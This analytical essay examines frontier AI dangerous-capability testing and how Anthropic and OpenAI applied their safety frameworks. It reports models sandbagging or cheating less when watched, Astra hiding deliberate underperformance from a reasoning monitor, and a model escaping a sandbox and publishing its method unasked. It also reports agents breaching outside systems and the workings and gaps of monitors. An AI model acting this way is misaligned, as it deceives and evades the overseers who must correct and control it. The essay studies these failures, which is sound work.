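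People must then decide what the scores mean. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of Anthropic's system card for its newest model, quotes the results of one biology exercise. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. In a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. But no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were.

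Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 was below its threshold for new kinds of weapon. Mowshowitz agrees but complains, fairly, that Anthropic never explained what result would have put the model above it. A fixed cutoff would be hard to choose, since a model might do well on speed and badly on judgement, as this one did. But without any cutoff, outsiders can't predict the decision even with all the scores, and a company under pressure to release can interpret each modest improvement as not quite enough to cross the threshold.

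### What a run of failures proves

Suppose that a model fails every one of n tasks. If its true success rate on such tasks is p, and the tasks are independent, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with this result, a tester sets that chance to 5% and solves for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When a model fails every task in a test, the 95% upper bound on its true success rate is the highest rate at which that result would still happen at least 5% of the time. For 20 tasks the bound is 13.9%, so a model that fails all 20 could still succeed about one time in seven. For 100 tasks it is 3.0%.

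A 3% success rate can still be unsafe because an attacker can try more than once. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the success rate per attempt. With p at the 3% bound, this is 78% for 50 attempts.

| Tasks, all failed | 95% upper bound on success rate | Chance of at least one success in 50 attempts, at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 78% |
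| 300 | 1.0% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 14% |
| 2,920 | 0.1% | 5% |

These are worst cases, and the true rate may well be zero. But the test can't distinguish zero from 3%, and the difference matters a great deal for an attack that is cheap and easy to repeat. It matters less where each attempt takes an attacker months of work or carries a high risk of arrest.

Few dangerous-capability tests have thousands of tasks, and good tasks are expensive. METR (2026) estimates that measuring whether a model succeeds 99% of the time would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of difficulty, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. Faulty tasks are especially misleading when a test is meant to rule out a capability, because failing an unsolvable task looks the same as lacking the capability.

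Repeating tasks can't fully replace writing new ones. On tasks that take a human expert 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Six attempts at each of 20 tasks make 120 attempts, which would give a bound of 2.5% if they were independent. If the model always fails the same tasks for the same reasons, the 120 attempts provide only as much information as 20, and the bound is still 13.9%.

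The formula's bound also applies only to the conditions of the test. In the first test of the hypothetical Heron, three successes in forty give an upper bound of about 18% by a similar calculation. With better tools and more time, Heron succeeded in thirty of forty, or 75%. The first bound was correct for Heron with clumsy tools and less time. A larger sample would have made that estimate more precise, but it would not have shown the company what Heron could do under better conditions.

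### Testing intervals and safety buffers

A developer tests at intervals, so its newest model may cross a threshold between tests. The usual remedy is a safety buffer, which means the developer acts when a model reaches a warning score set below the threshold. The buffer has to be at least as large as the progress the developer expects before the next test.

The first version of Google's framework, from May 2024, turned this into a rule. Google aimed to test its models at every sixfold rise in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). Effective compute combines computing power, the size of the model and its training data, and improvements in algorithms into a single measure. Google intended to design "early warning evaluations" that a model would pass at least one of these intervals before it reached the dangerous level. A model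 that failed the warning test would be due for another test before it could become dangerous.

This only works if the developer can predict how ability grows with effective compute. Anthropic's first policy also mentioned a sixfold buffer, but in October 2024 the company conceded that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish that buffer, and that its techniques could not confidently predict how ability would grow. It relied on rough estimates instead. It also reported finishing its latest tests three days after a three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed elicitation. That was reasonable when models were improving more slowly, since one careful test can be more useful than two hurried ones.

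The pace has since increased. METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the time horizon's doubling time at about 185 days in 2024. After METR updated its figures in November 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or 110 days.

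An ability that doubles every 3.6 months grows by a factor of 1.8 in three months, 3.2 in six months and 10 in a year. At the 2024 rate, it would only have doubled in six months. Faisal puts the best recent models at tasks of about one working week, so at the current pace the best models six months later would manage tasks of about three weeks. A developer that tests twice a year and wants to act before its models can do three weeks of work would therefore have to act when they can do one week of work.

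The calculation describes progress across successive models, because a finished model's capability does not keep doubling, although better tools can increase it. It also applies a trend in software to other dangers. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but their starting points were very different.

Even within software, doubling the time horizon does not always mean the same increase in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The trend seems solid, since the doubling time changed by less than 10% when *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied how the analysis treats human completion times. The horizons were less certain,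 and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is more than four months of progress at the current pace, so a buffer has to allow for measurement error as well as growth.

Tests can also stop unexpectedly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, paused its highest-risk cyber tests after agents in one of them acted against real people. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it reported the incident in August and resumed most of its testing around the start of October. The pause was sensible, but developers kept improving their models during it.

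### Tests that models have outgrown

A test is saturated when models pass so much of it that their scores no longer distinguish them. Saturation makes it especially hard to rule out that a model has reached a given level, because setting an upper limit on its ability requires tasks that it fails. If the model passes nearly everything, the result gives only a lower limit.

The time-horizon test came close to this in early 2026. METR (2026) had just enlarged it from 170 to 228 tasks, 31 of which take a human at least eight hours, up from 14. Weeks later, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), a METR researcher, warns in the post *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* against taking the 12 hours literally, partly because the human times for the longest tasks are often guesses. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months,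 models would need more than a year to get from the bottom of the confidence interval to the top.

METR then tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports a result of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks were that long. METR stopped giving precise estimates above 16 hours, although it thought the test could still identify a model much stronger than the known ones.

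Anthropic had the same problem with a formal threshold. Its policy at the time required a case for safety once a model could fully automate entry-level AI research. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Opus 4.6 was below this threshold, but it acknowledged, as it had for Opus 4.5, that ruling the threshold out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had therefore promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every future model clearly stronger than Opus 4.5. This was a good response to doubt, since the extra work no longer depended on deciding whether a model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic dropped the threshold later in February.

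Testers have responded with longer and messier tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were also becoming harder to measure. METR's new set includes tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI tests, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Tasks like these leave room to measure improvement, but a computer can't mark them, so the results depend more on who grades them.

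Tests can also measure how much a model helps people. In a pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave participants eight hours to make a training program run faster, and randomly assigned them either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This kind of test is hard to saturate, but one task is weak evidence about research in general, and the pilot did not measure the speed-up over working without AI.

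Even with better measurement, the range of plausible estimates may span a threshold. Mowshowitz cites METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research and development at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as three. Anthropic's current threshold is a doubling in the rate of AI progress, which is not quite the same quantity. Mowshowitz objects to Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not reached it. The estimate is too close to the threshold to settle the dispute, but it makes a confident claim that the model is below the threshold hard to defend.

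### Models that recognise a test

Everything so far assumes that the model is trying. A model that recognises a test might behave better than it normally would, or sandbag by performing worse on purpose. Sandbagging would directly undermine the calculation used to rule out a capability. If a model fails 100 tasks but really tried on only half of them, the upper bound on its success rate rises from 3% to about 6%. If it never tried, the failures are not evidence about its ability.

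Models now commonly recognize tests. In one test before the release of Mythos 5.2, AISI found that the model considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings. The model may have considered this possibility without believing it. The figure also doesn't show that the model can tell tests from real work, since a model that always wondered about this would score very high too. Finding out would require comparing the figure with the rate in ordinary use.

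A model may recognize that it is being tested without changing what it does. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses an audit in which Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity. In 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the choices changed or in which direction.

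In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting way to cheat. Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, cheated in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a test of behaviour. The same line made almost no difference for the older Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). peralice calls the work tentative, and the comparison covers a single task.

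This is evidence that a model may behave better when it thinks someone is watching, which is a good reason to distrust tests of honesty or obedience. It is not evidence of hidden skill, because that would require a model to fail dangerous tasks it could have completed, and neither the 96% nor the fall in cheating shows this happening. The 96% does, however, undercut the argument that a model could not be sandbagging because it would not know when to do it.

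Testers can look for sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose, in the model's written reasoning. METR used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning, which helped it conclude that the model was probably not sandbagging (*Progress Report*, 2025). OpenAI's answers to a checklist gave METR further confidence. The method depends on models continuing to write down their reasoning, and AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Apollo Research (2026), which also tests models, argues that outside testers need access to a model's internal workings because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

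Cheating also makes test results harder to interpret. If a model finds the answer in a file it was not supposed to open, counting the run as a success overstates its skill at the task, but counting it as a failure may understate that skill, since the model might have solved the task without cheating. The Decoder reports that cheating heavily compromised METR's investigation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

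### When a test overstates the danger

Tests can also overstate how much a model would help an ordinary customer. Testers normally switch off a model's safeguards for cyber tests, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) notes. This is the right way to measure capability, because a refusal would otherwise look like inability. But the score then applies to the model without safeguards, and customers whose requests pass through filters and monitoring may get much less help.

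Practice networks also often lack defenders. According to The Decoder, AISI found that Mythos Preview could carry out complete network attacks, but expected this to affect only weak, unprotected networks at first. Newer models have since beaten a hardened practice network at AISI, but nobody was actively defending that one either. If Heron's forty practice networks also had no defenders, its thirty successes would be strong evidence of hacking skill but would not prove that it could break into a well-defended company, which is what the threshold describes.

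Test tasks are also tidier than real work. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and AI performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic scoring. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes skilled people who are new to it, so a two-hour task might take less time for someone who already knows the project. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, even though two had the highest scores on Epoch's own capabilities index.

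These limits are a reason to be careful about predicting harm from a score, but they don't make it any safer to rule out a capability based on tests. A model can do poorly at an employee's job and still be very good at finding flaws in software. Overrating a model can also do harm, because defenders use the same skill. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to look for weaknesses in Firefox, and The Decoder reports that Mozilla fixed a record 423 security issues in April 2026. A developer that withheld such a model because of an inflated score would leave some of those weaknesses for attackers to find.

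## What do developers do when a model exceeds what their framework provides for?

When a developer can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, or finds an ability that no threshold covers, it still has to decide who may use the model and with what safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI faced this decision three times between May 2025 and September 2026, with a different amount of written guidance each time. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's policy had a threshold and matching safeguards, and the only doubt was whether the model had reached the threshold. Its policy had no relevant threshold for Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI's framework had a threshold for Astra but no safeguards to go with it.

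### Precaution: Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections than it had used for any earlier model. The threshold for ASL-3 was the ability to "significantly assist" people with a basic science background in obtaining, making or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 had crossed that threshold, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

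Claude 3.7 Sonnet was far enough below the threshold that the old protections sufficed, but it had improved on tasks that stand in for weapons work. Anthropic therefore decided to build the stricter protections for its next top model, whether or not that model turned out to need them. It wanted them ready in time and expected to need practice running them. Claude Opus 4 then did clearly better than 3.7 Sonnet on some of those tasks, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried before.

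Anthropic called its activation of ASL3 protections for Opus 4 precautionary, but the step was probably less voluntary than that suggests. *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that Anthropic's policy required the higher standard for any model that had reached a threshold, and for any model the company had not yet found to be "sufficiently far below" it. Opus 4 seems to have met the second condition. Anthropic chose to start work on the protections early, but by the time of the launch it had little alternative under its policy to applying them.

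This is a good rule because it favours safeguards when a model's danger is in doubt. If a developer doesn't have to act until it has proved that a model is dangerous, every delay in testing also delays the safeguards. Anthropic noted that determining a model's status takes longer as the model gets closer to a threshold, so such a developer would wait longest to protect the models that most needed safeguards.

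The policy required safeguards that were "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability" but left the methods to Anthropic. Anthropic relied mainly on AI classifiers that screen conversations. It designed them to stop universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that reliably get around a model's protections. Anthropic worried more about these than about a single harmful answer because a weapons project would need help over a long period and many conversations. It also planned to patch newly found jailbreaks within days or weeks.

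Anthropic put more than 100 security controls in place to protect the model's weights. One of them limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the weights are large, a thief would have to move data for a long time or at a suspicious speed.

The threshold covered four kinds of weapon, but the safeguards' classifiers initially covered only biological ones. Anthropic could leave open whether Opus 4 had reached this threshold, but the policy still required it to conclude that the model did not need the next level, ASL-4.

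Anthropic kept open the option of removing the protections if further tests cleared the model. That question seems to have become less urgent. Eleven months later, Anthropic still found it hard to be confident about whether a model passes the equivalent threshold, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. It applied its protections anyway, and explained that it may analyse a threshold in less detail once the safeguards for it are in place. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar decision. OpenAI treated Astra as High for biological and chemical weapons because it exceeded the warning score on three of four tests, although two of those tests may be too easy for current models.

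Precaution of this kind saves a developer from arguing over borderline results, but it also gives the developer less reason to find out how capable the model is. That does little harm while the model is near the threshold, but if the model is far above it, the safeguards may be too weak and nobody may be checking.

### Restricted release: Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The policy in force, version 3.1, was five days old and had essentially the same four thresholds as the current version. None of them covered customers using a model to break into computers.

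Anthropic nevertheless withheld the model from general release. The public already knew about the model from a leak. Anthropic's Project Glasswing programme offered access to organisations that maintain important software, for defensive security work only. In a footnote to the system card, Anthropic stated that the decision to withhold the model "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements".

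The policy would apparently have allowed a general release. Anthropic considered its ASL-3 protections sufficient for known weapons, and it thought the risk from new weapons would stay low even if anyone could use the model. It decided the model had not reached the automated research threshold, though with less confidence than for any earlier model. The threshold for sabotage by misaligned models did apply, and the model's hacking skill increased the damage it could do if misaligned. But the company's plan for that threshold was to monitor and report on the risk, which it judged very low.

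The decision rested on tests showing that Mythos Preview could, with little human guidance, find zero-days (flaws unknown to a program's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers and turn many of them into working attacks. Anthropic's older Opus 4.6 had exploited a set of flaws in Firefox only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic turned that exercise into a formal test of 250 attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded very reliably. Almost every success used the same two flaws, so Anthropic removed them and reran the test, and the model found others it could use. The test left out the browser's protective sandbox, so a success did not amount to taking over a real user's computer.

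Outside testers also found limits. Mythos Preview completed a simulated corporate network attack that would take an expert more than 10 hours, but it failed in a simulated industrial control network and found no new way to escape a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox.

No rule required the restriction, so no rule governed how it would end, but the system card outlined a plan for general release. Anthropic had built classifiers that sort cyber requests into three groups: prohibited uses, such as writing computer worms; high-risk uses that are sometimes legitimate, such as developing exploits; and common uses that could cause harm, such as looking for flaws. For the Glasswing partners, Anthropic only monitored these requests. In a general release, it planned to block the first group and, in many or most cases, the second.

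Anthropic later released a more capable model along these lines, in two forms. Claude Fable 5 is for general use, and its safeguards block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 is the same model with the relevant safeguards lifted, and Anthropic offered it only to a few trusted partners, beginning with those in Glasswing. The filtering had changed, but the policy still had no cyber threshold in July 2026, so Anthropic decided for itself when the filters were good enough.

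Anthropic also improvised internally. Before staff could use an early version of Mythos Preview widely, the company held a 24-hour review of the model's alignment, the first time it had done so. Internal use began on 24 February 2026, the day version 3.0 of the policy took effect. The review was sensible, but a day of testing can't find everything. In a test reported later, a researcher's simulated user told an early internal version to escape from a sandbox and send a message. The model did both, and then, without being asked, posted details of its method on several obscure public websites.

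In a discussion under the post *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier*, readers disagreed about what the footnote implied. One interpretation was that the policy had failed to control the release. A commenter objected that Anthropic may only have meant that the danger was specific to hacking, not that the model was too powerful in general. The commenter may be right about Anthropic's meaning, but a policy on catastrophic risk still has a level gap if it omits the one ability that its company considers too dangerous to release.

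The policy did require Anthropic to publish a discussion of how a significantly more capable model changed its assessment of risk, and Anthropic included one in the system card. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that the discussion came too late. Whether it did depends on when the model first counted as publicly deployed.

Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* objects more broadly that Anthropic's choice to restrict access appears reasonable, but no regulator could have demanded it, and the next company might decide on a fast, wide release of a model with the same abilities. Access restrictions can also fail. Within weeks of the announcement, unauthorised users had reportedly gained access to Mythos. A cyber threshold in Anthropic's policy would not have bound other companies or kept intruders out, but it would have let outsiders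 know in advance what Anthropic considered too dangerous and hold the company to that standard when it released its next model.

### Pausing and hardening: Astra

OpenAI's framework had a cyber threshold, and on the night of 6 August 2026 the company concluded that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level. It published that conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI was already responding to the July breach at Hugging Face, which did not involve Astra, and the two responses overlapped.

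| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI had concluded | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| July | Its agents had broken into another company's systems during a test | Paused research runs in which models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed them one by one |
| 7 August | Astra might be Critical | Paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements |
| 18 August | Astra might be Critical | Announced that it had paused some training for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run |
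| 28 August | New safety and security requirements were in place | Restarted a large training run |
| 1 September | Astra was Critical | Published its evidence and the safeguards it required |
| 3 September | The safeguards were sufficient | Released Astra, with limits on cyber work |

The pause in work on Astra that began on 7 August clearly followed from the possible Critical rating. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at Critical, and that OpenAI had never before paused development for safety reasons. The two-week training pause is less clearly due to the framework, because OpenAI's September account linked it to the Hugging Face breach, after which the company wanted to harden its training systems.

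Neither pause stopped all work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the two-week pause as covering reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. Some training and testing of Astra could continue because it already met the new requirements. A "significant number" of other jobs were still waiting on 18 August, and OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new systems first.

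The new requirements included stronger isolation for any job that runs model-written code, and networks designed so that a single break-in would not open a path to the internet. OpenAI had previously focused its monitoring on the uses it considered riskiest, such as internal coding agents and frontier training runs, and had left some training and other work with tools unmonitored. After 7 August, it required monitoring whenever Astra used tools.

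The monitoring starts with simple detectors that read the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass anything worrying to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a problem. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The two steps could take an hour in total, which is short compared with the time Astra needs to develop a difficult attack but long compared with the time it would need to use one it had already developed.

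OpenAI estimated that monitoring a model takes about 20% as much computing power as running it. The figure varies a lot between jobs and applies only to the use being monitored, not to all of OpenAI's computing. That is still a lot of computing power, which a competitor could save by skipping the monitoring.

### The evidence for the Critical rating

The Critical threshold, which requires zero-day exploits in many hardened systems or a new strategy for attacking them, is hard to assess with a standard test. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test based on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in Chrome. OpenAI warned that the score might be inflated because Astra could have seen some of the flaws in training. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and used a different published flaw from memory instead.

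OpenAI therefore built a second version of the test from 20 serious flaws that became public only after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two zero-days in the process.

The most relevant evidence came from long tests on real, widely used software. OpenAI's experts monitored the tests for safety and checked the results, but they could not offer ideas or steer the research. Astra could use the web and direct up to 64 subordinate agents. After 29 hours, it had a working attack on a browser, but the experts found that this version lacked some of the public release's protections. They asked it to adapt the attack to the official version, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test on a hardened operating system, it took less than 12 hours to turn a newly discovered flaw into full control of the machine.

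Irregular, an outside security company, reported more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's successes included zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. However, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

OpenAI's detailed evidence for rating Astra Critical covers one browser and one operating system, which is not "many" on a strict reading. But applying a safety policy that strictly would be unwise, and later tests by the UK AI Security Institute supported the rating. If OpenAI rated Astra Critical a little early, that was less dangerous than doing so too late.

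### The safeguards at release

OpenAI required protection against criminals using Astra and against Astra attacking something without being told to. To guard against criminal use, it trained the model to refuse more reliably. In tests with prompts designed to defeat refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful cyber requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate filters add further protection, and customers who look risky get stricter refusals.

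The largest restriction is on who can use Astra for advanced cyber work. OpenAI first gave access to a small group of testers and planned to expand it through Daybreak Blue, a programme for vetted defenders. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for a demonstration exploit under the ordinary settings and 92% under Daybreak Blue. Defenders need such exploits to prove that a flaw is real, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported that OpenAI acknowledged the restriction would block some legitimate security work.

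The internal safeguards are stricter than anything OpenAI had described for earlier models. They include encryption of stored copies of the model, an alignment test that can block internal use, and a period of restricted use before most staff get access. OpenAI also gave the public version a misalignment monitor similar to its internal one. The monitor runs alongside the model and can pause a conversation, but OpenAI concedes that it may miss something or act too late. For some API requests, the monitor can send an alert but can't stop the work automatically.

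Astra was also harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. When testers told Astra to do badly on a set of questions and hide the fact, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate failures, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that if Astra secretly tried to underperform, the company "would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

This matters for the rating as well as the safeguards. But Astra hid its reasoning in this way only when told to evade detection, and it could not do so on harder work. When testers asked it to secretly solve difficult mathematics problems while writing code, a monitor that could see everything Astra did always noticed. An elaborate attack would probably need more written reasoning than a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question.

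### Did OpenAI's framework work?

The argument for the framework is that it led OpenAI to act. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow development until it had the right safeguards, "as required" by the framework. OpenAI compared the episode with June 2025, when it set out stronger safeguards as its models approached the High level for biology.

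The framework's April 2025 text supports much of this. More than a year before OpenAI had a Critical cyber model, it had written down what one could do, and its staff recognised the description when the test results came in. They also acted before they were sure. The framework's halt on development applies to Critical models, and on 7 August OpenAI knew only that Astra might be one.

It is also correct to object that OpenAI wrote the safeguards for its highest level only once a model had reached that level or was about to. The company defined the stricter security requirements in the weeks after the Hugging Face breach and published the standard for a Critical cyber model together with the rating.

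This timing left the halt with almost no effect. If the halt applied only from the formal rating, it ended as soon as it began. If the doubt on 7 August was enough to trigger the halt, OpenAI should have stopped developing Astra, yet it continued smaller-scale training and restarted a large run four days before it published the standard. OpenAI could reply that it had already specified the necessary controls internally, but that would meet the requirement only if the framework accepts internal specification.

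The two-part standard OpenAI published in September is quite general, and nothing in it depended on knowing Astra, so the company could have written it in 2025. By waiting, OpenAI set the standard when it already had the test results and a model it wanted to sell, and it released that model two days later. Even if the safeguards were good, outsiders had no earlier standard to compare them with. There are still good reasons not to fix every detail years in advance. A list of controls from 2025 might have missed the danger of agents breaking out of a test, which OpenAI learned about when it happened.

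Anthropic drew a different conclusion from the same summer's events. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), it argued that its guardrails prevented the kind of misaligned behaviour that might call for a pause. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Anthropic supported this argument with a 186-page risk report. Whether a pause was necessary therefore still depended on each company's confidence in its own safeguards.

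OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that the company again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. The August hardening had evidently left a way out, which OpenAI discovered through this incident rather than through a capability threshold.

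## Do developers change the thresholds as their models approach them?

Developers write their own frameworks and can rewrite them at any time. Anthropic has changed its thresholds repeatedly, sometimes as its models were approaching them. In the clearest case, it removed a threshold for AI research in February 2026, two weeks after acknowledging that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had reached it.

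### Anthropic's threshold for AI research

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had two thresholds for AI research. A model would reach the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Anthropic would then have to protect the model's weights to its ASL-3 standard and write an "affirmative case". The case would identify the main risks from a model with misaligned goals and explain how Anthropic had reduced them to acceptable levels.

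The higher threshold, AI R&D-5, was a dramatic acceleration in which one year brought as much progress as two average years between early 2018 and early 2024. Anthropic estimated that effective compute grew about 35-fold in an average year of that period. Two such years would multiply it by about 1,200 (35 × 35), which the company rounded to 1,000.

Anthropic could rule out both thresholds if a model couldn't do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 suggests that this shortcut no longer worked by early 2026, so Anthropic had to judge directly whether the model could replace a junior researcher. On 10 February it decided that Opus 4.6 could not.

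Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped the entry-level threshold. A model now reached the threshold for automated research if it could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one, Anthropic's previous definition of AI R&D-5. The nearest research threshold was therefore much further from the same model's capabilities.

In the second of two posts titled *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Mowshowitz objects to the missing lower threshold. He reports that Opus 4.6 estimated its own contribution to the speed of AI progress at about 9%, and that an OpenAI model put it at about 30%. He suspects both guesses are too low, but the new threshold is a 100% increase, and he wants another in between. Anthropic conceded in version 3.0 that earlier or more measurable thresholds might be sensible, but it had not added one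 by July.

Anthropic's main worry at the old AI R&D-4 threshold was that a model might sabotage the company's work from inside, and version 3.0 addresses that worry with a new threshold for sabotage. The new threshold applies to heavily used systems with only "moderate" capacity for independent action, so a model may well reach it sooner than AI R&D-4. However, Anthropic itself now plans to describe the risk and its monitoring at this threshold, and no longer promises an affirmative case that the risk is acceptable. Williams and Freund expect that its Risk Reports may still include some of the same analysis.

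### Doubling progress and doubling productivity

In the new wording, "compressing two years into one" could mean either that AI had doubled the pace at which AI systems improve or that it had doubled researchers' productivity. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), effective 2 April, specified the first meaning and noted that doubling research inputs does not necessarily double progress.

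Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the speed of progress is proportional to the square root of research labour, and computing power stays the same. If AI doubles every researcher's productivity, the company in effect has twice as much labour, and progress becomes √2, or about 1.41, times as fast. A year that would have brought a ninefold gain now brings about a 22-fold gain (9 to the power of 1.41), whereas doubling the speed of progress would bring an 81-fold gain.

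| Illustrative assumption: progress varies with | Speed of progress if productivity doubles | Speed of progress if productivity quadruples | Productivity gain needed to double progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research labour | 2 times | 4 times | 2 times |
| Its square root | 1.41 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| Its cube root | 1.26 times | 1.59 times | 8 times |

The choice of meaning mattered five days later, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Staff who used the model reported an average fourfold productivity gain. If those reports were accurate, the model would have been far above a threshold based on productivity, right at the threshold under the square-root assumption, and below it under the cube-root assumption. Staff may also have overestimated their gains. Anthropic decided that the model was below the threshold.

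Despite the timing, the clarification was probably honest. Version 2.2 had measured growth in the effective compute of the world's most capable model, which depends on research results and not directly on each researcher's productivity, so Anthropic was confirming the older meaning.

Anthropic described the changes in version 3.1 as minor, but they included a new baseline. Versions 2.2 and 3.0 compared progress with the years 2018 to 2024, whereas version 3.1 compared it with the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. Version 3.1 also required that automation be a plausible cause of the acceleration. This requirement fixed a fault in version 2.2, under which a burst of spending on chips could have met the definition without any contribution from AI. Version 3.1 also added a second way to cross the threshold, which was for AI to replace all of Anthropic's researchers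 and engineers at a competitive cost.

In July, Anthropic added that steady progress does not count even if AI prevented a dramatic slowdown, which seems to narrow the test. If the pace of progress would have halved without AI but AI kept it steady, progress is twice as fast as it would otherwise have been. That appears to satisfy the comparison in version 3.1 but not the July wording. Anthropic could reply that version 3.1 already referred to a trend that might lead to even greater acceleration. Still, the difference could decide a real case, because METR has since estimated that AI speeds up research and development at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9.

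### What else changed in version 3.0

The rewrite affected almost every part of the policy.

| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | No training or deployment of models capable of catastrophe without adequate safeguards | A promise to delay only in certain situations that depend on competitors |
| ASL-4 | The expected standard for the highest thresholds, with details to follow | No ASL-4; developers should make a "strong argument" for safety |
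| Security against state-level attackers | Required at AI R&D-5 and expected at the higher weapons threshold | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| Cyber operations | Under assessment, with a threshold possible later | Removed |
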